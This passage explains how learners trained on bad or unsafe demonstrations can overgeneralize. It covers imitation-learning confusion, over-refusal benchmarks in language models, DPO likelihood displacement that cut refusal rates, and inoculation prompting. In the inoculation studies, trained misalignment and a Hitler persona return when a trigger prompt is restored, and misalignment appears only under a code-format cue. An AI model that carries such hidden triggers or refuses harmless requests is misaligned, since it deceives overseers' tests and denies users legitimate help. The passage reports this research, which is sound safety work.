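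Overbroad avoidance doesn't require a mistake in the data. Suppose good drivers who come up behind a tractor overtake it half the time and wait half the time, while unsafe drivers overtake 90% of the time. ContraDICE's objective pulls the learner toward the good drivers and pushes it away from the unsafe ones. If we treat this as a single decision with no effect on later ones and set the repulsion weight to 0.5, the best policy is

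$$d \;\propto\; \frac{d_G^2}{d_B} = \Big(\frac{0.5^2}{0.9},\; \frac{0.5^2}{0.1}\Big) \approx (0.28,\; 2.5).$$

Scaled to add up to 1, this is (0.1, 0.9), so the learner overtakes only 10% of the time, although the good drivers do so half the time. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes exact knowledge of both groups. With a repulsion weight of 0.2, the learner overtakes 37% of the time, and with 0.8, about once in 6,600 chances. SafeDICE would delete overtaking altogether, just as its rule deleted the safe drivers' hard braking in an earlier example.

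The cause here may be missing information. Suppose the road ahead is clear half the time, and good drivers overtake exactly when it is clear. Unsafe drivers also overtake whenever it is clear, and 80% of the time when it isn't, which gives the same overall figures as before. If the recorded state includes whether the road is clear, the two groups differ only when it is blocked, so the learner can overtake on a clear road as often as the good drivers do.

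### The brake light and the extra blocks

More information can also make a learner worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings it predicts braking very well. The network that sees the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. When that network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

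De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple control tasks and video games. When they added the previous action to the learner's input, it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. As with ChauffeurNet, better predictions didn't lead to better driving, although the results varied widely between tests.

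Crash recordings can cause this kind of confusion too. Suppose a deer runs into the road in 100 of 10,000 drives. Ninety of the drivers brake hard, and nine of them still hit the deer. The other ten don't brake, and all of them hit it. Braking therefore cuts the risk from 100% to 10%. But drives with hard braking end in a crash 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for all other drives. A learner that can't detect the deer would estimate that hard braking is about a hundred times as dangerous as ordinary driving, and might learn to avoid braking hard.

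In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in GAIL, where the learner's own practice runs serve as the bad examples. A simulated robot arm had to lift a red block, and the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. The discriminator memorized the blocks' starting positions in the 100 human demonstrations, so it could recognize the learner's runs regardless of what the arm did, which made its scores of little use as a reward.

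To check this explanation, the researchers started the practice runs with block positions copied from the demonstrations. The positions then no longer distinguished practice runs from demonstrations, and the robot did much better.

Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each run, when the arm has hardly moved. If the discriminator can tell the human's early frames from the learner's, it must be using something irrelevant, so training reverses the discriminator's objective on those frames until its accuracy drops below 50%. The table shows approximate rewards out of 200. Both methods stopped each practice run once it began to succeed, so that few successes counted as bad examples. "Varied images" means the researchers randomly changed the images' brightness, cropping and angle, among other things.

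| Task | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| One block, varied images | 165 | 155 |
| One block, original images | 115 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks, varied images | 30 | 180 |
| Two extra blocks, original images | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL worked only in combination with varied images. The early frames alone didn't solve the problem.

The same idea could serve as a check on recorded failures. If a classifier can separate safe runs from unsafe ones by their first frames, it may be using the lighting or the operator's habits. But some failures have a cause visible at the start, such as a low battery. Training the classifier to ignore the early frames would then make it miss the real cause, so someone has to decide which early differences matter.

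### Finding out which features matter

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of its inputs by randomly hiding some of them during training. Each subset represents a guess about which inputs influence the expert. The learner then tests the guesses, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the guesses lead to different actions, or by acting on them and comparing the rewards. Acting on a wrong guess could be dangerous in a real car, since the learner might test whether it can ignore pedestrians.

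The number of subsets also grows quickly, passing a million with 20 inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes the method for this and for needing practice in the environment. Its own method deals only with learners that copy the previous action but works entirely offline.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that people can usually choose how a run starts. For example, someone could switch the dashboard light on or off at random before the driver takes over. If the driver's first action doesn't depend on the light, the learner can ignore it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never makes the learner ignore an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

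*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives an exact condition for a policy that isn't confused. If *u* is the feature that should determine the action, such as an object's shape and position, and *v* is an irrelevant one, such as the background texture, then

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u).$$

In the corridor, *u* is the robot's position and *v* is the lamp's state. Switching the lamp on and off at every cell would test the condition directly. The test is harder in a kitchen, where nobody can list every irrelevant feature in advance.

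Researchers are still looking for remedies that work for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *PerturBot* (2026) proposes training with perturbations. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes vision modeled on the eye, which sees sharply only where it looks. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) has the model predict future features that stay the same across settings.

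### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) found it in several leading language models of the time. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball, on the grounds that such questions were "not meaningful". The paper attributes over-refusal to *lexical overfitting*, an excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. Such refusals are spurious as well as too broad, because "blow up" appears in many harmful requests but doesn't make a request harmful.

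Models have improved on over-refusal tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on public test sets in August 2026 and found that the older over-refusal sets left little room for improvement. Jordan counted the models' own refusals apart from prompts that a provider's separate filter blocked. Retraining a model wouldn't change what the filter blocks.

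Refusal rates can be much higher in specialized fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts in three tiers of risk. Claude Opus 4.7, since followed by newer versions, refused 91.7% of requests in the benign tier and 100% in the other two. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 180 answers across all three tiers. Neither model distinguished well between benign and risky requests. The benign tier had only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the refusal rate could be quite different for other benign requests.

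Prompt framing also affects refusal rates. Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one of four alternative framings. A developer who measured over-refusal with only one framing could easily miss this increase.

*Contrast pairs*, which match a harmful request with a harmless look-alike, are one way to reduce over-refusal. They are much like Winston's near misses. Suppose 100 training requests contain the word "kill", and 95 of them are harmful. A model that refuses all of them is right 95% of the time, so training does little to teach it anything else. A developer then writes a harmless partner for each harmful request, for example "How do I kill the ants in my kitchen?" for "How do I kill my neighbor's cat?" Refusing every request with "kill" is now right only 49% of the time, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

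The pairs only help with the cues they cover, so they wouldn't stop the model from refusing a harmless question about poisons unless the developer also wrote pairs about poisons. *XSTest* found that system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) can also change how often a model refuses, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without over-refusal.

### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

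Preference training can make preferred responses less likely even when the pairs are correctly labeled. DPO, described earlier, widens the gap in log probability between a preferred response and a rejected one, which can happen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*, defined as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the training loss improves. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may be better or worse.

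A small example shows how this can happen. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, *h*. Each possible token also has a vector, and the token's logit is the product of the two. If only *h* changes, a DPO step moves it in the direction

$$\Delta h \;\propto\; W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{rejected}} .$$

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0.5) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", and *h* starts at (0, 4). The first number roughly measures agreement. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving *h* away from "Never" moves it toward agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" adds (1, 0.5) to *h*, which gives the following result.

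| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 79% | 55% |
| Never (rejected) | 11% | 2% |
| Yes | 11% | 43% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rose from about 7 to 26, as intended, but the model now outputs "Yes" four times as often. The earlier calculation with Alice's apples didn't show this effect because it let each answer's logit change independently.

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never".

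They then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer. But both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so the training mostly contrasted one refusal with another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training rewarded only refusal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain these drops.

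To find the pairs responsible, the researchers add up the model's internal vectors over each response, which gives *h*⁺ for the preferred response and *h*⁻ for the rejected one. They then compute

$$h^+\cdot h^- - \lVert h^+\rVert^2 .$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. Training on high-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict the effect.

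Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an ordinary loss for copying the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Discarding 95% of the data is a major drawback of filtering, though many of those pairs contained little information about when to refuse.

Contrast pairs can also cause displacement. For example, "I can't help with that" may be the preferred response to a harmful request and the rejected response to the harmless request paired with it. Razin and colleagues show that such contradictory examples can make the preferred response less likely. Refusals that refer to the particular request should reduce the conflict, because the same sentence would no longer be preferred for one prompt and rejected for the other.

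Later work disagrees about how much of this needs fixing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that training on one response also affects others with a similar meaning. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that some displacement is a normal part of learning, because training for complex tasks spreads probability over more responses. This is plausible for requests with many good answers, but less reassuring for requests the model should refuse, because the probability may go to harmful answers.

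Most fixes change the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely, and anchored preference optimization, which gives the developer more control over whether each response's likelihood rises or falls. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the optimization into two levels, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the original model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls the problem critical, and argues that similar pairs can contain useful information even when DPO can't use them safely.

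### When the warning becomes a trigger

A developer may want to keep bad examples in the training data because they also contain something useful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose training with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removing the prompt. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals.

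Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted behavior less surprising. In ordinary training, the push toward a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the prompt and 99% with it, the prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.01. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

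They also tested inoculation against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment. However, the inoculated models still learned to write insecure code, and did so even without the prompt.

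Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt stating that the model gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia and is truthful otherwise. When they then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, a prompt stating that the model gives *right* answers had no such effect.

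Another of their experiments had a more worrying result. They trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name in the format of those 90 answers. Of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven said it at most 1% of the time once the prompt was removed. Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behavior back at substantial rates, although the rates varied a great deal between models. When models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought the behavior back.

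These models avoided the bad behavior without the mark but often repeated it when the mark returned. The mark's meaning mattered less than one would hope. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker and found that negating the prompt often still produced bad behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recovered more of the behavior when the model's internal representations of them were more similar to that of the original prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did.

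The problem remains when bad examples are mixed, unmarked, with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. A test without such cues would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

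Newer versions of inoculation make the trigger narrower or harder to use. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a stratified version, which led to less of the unwanted behavior than the ordinary version in all 36 comparisons. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the bad behavior with a newly trained token that users can't type. When users typed the English description, at most 8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 12% to 32% for a method that trains with the description itself. But OLMo, one of the three models tested, also lost part of the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to disable the trigger by restoring the prompt in further training and teaching the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

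### A car that stops on the motorway

One could accept overbroad avoidance as the price of safety. This is reasonable if the avoided behavior could do serious harm and the alternative is cheap and safe. Let *p* be the probability that an action causes harm, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of avoiding the action. Avoidance is then worthwhile when

$$pH > C .$$

If a fall is as bad as 500 extra steps and the straight path has a 1% chance of a fall, going straight has an expected penalty of 5 steps. A two-step detour is worth taking, even though 99 in 100 detours turn out to be unnecessary.

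False alarms do more harm when avoidance is itself dangerous. Suppose a car stops whenever the scene ahead resembles the moments before a recorded crash, and one stop in 1,000 prevents a crash. In a parking lot, stopping is nearly harmless, so the false alarms only waste time. But if one stop in 200 on a motorway leads to a collision from behind, 1,000 stops will cause five crashes while preventing one.

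At night, a driver approaches the stopped car at 108 km/h with headlights that reach 60 m. The driver covers 45 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which leaves 15 m for braking. Even with hard braking, the driver hits the stopped car at about 95 km/h.

The training data may not show that stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. Good drivers seldom do it, and most crash recordings show moving cars, so a learner could conclude that stopping is always safe. Developers could correct this by adding failures caused by excessive caution to the negative demonstrations. They would also need to show the learner what to do instead, such as slowing down early or pulling onto the shoulder.

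Refusals can cause harm in the same way. A parent may ask how many painkillers are dangerous because a child has just swallowed some. A model that refuses delays the parent, when it could treat the question as an emergency and give the number for poison control. Refusing a biologist's benign question does less harm but may also prevent little, since another model will often answer. Caution is easier to justify when the answer would substantially increase someone's ability to do serious harm and isn't available elsewhere.
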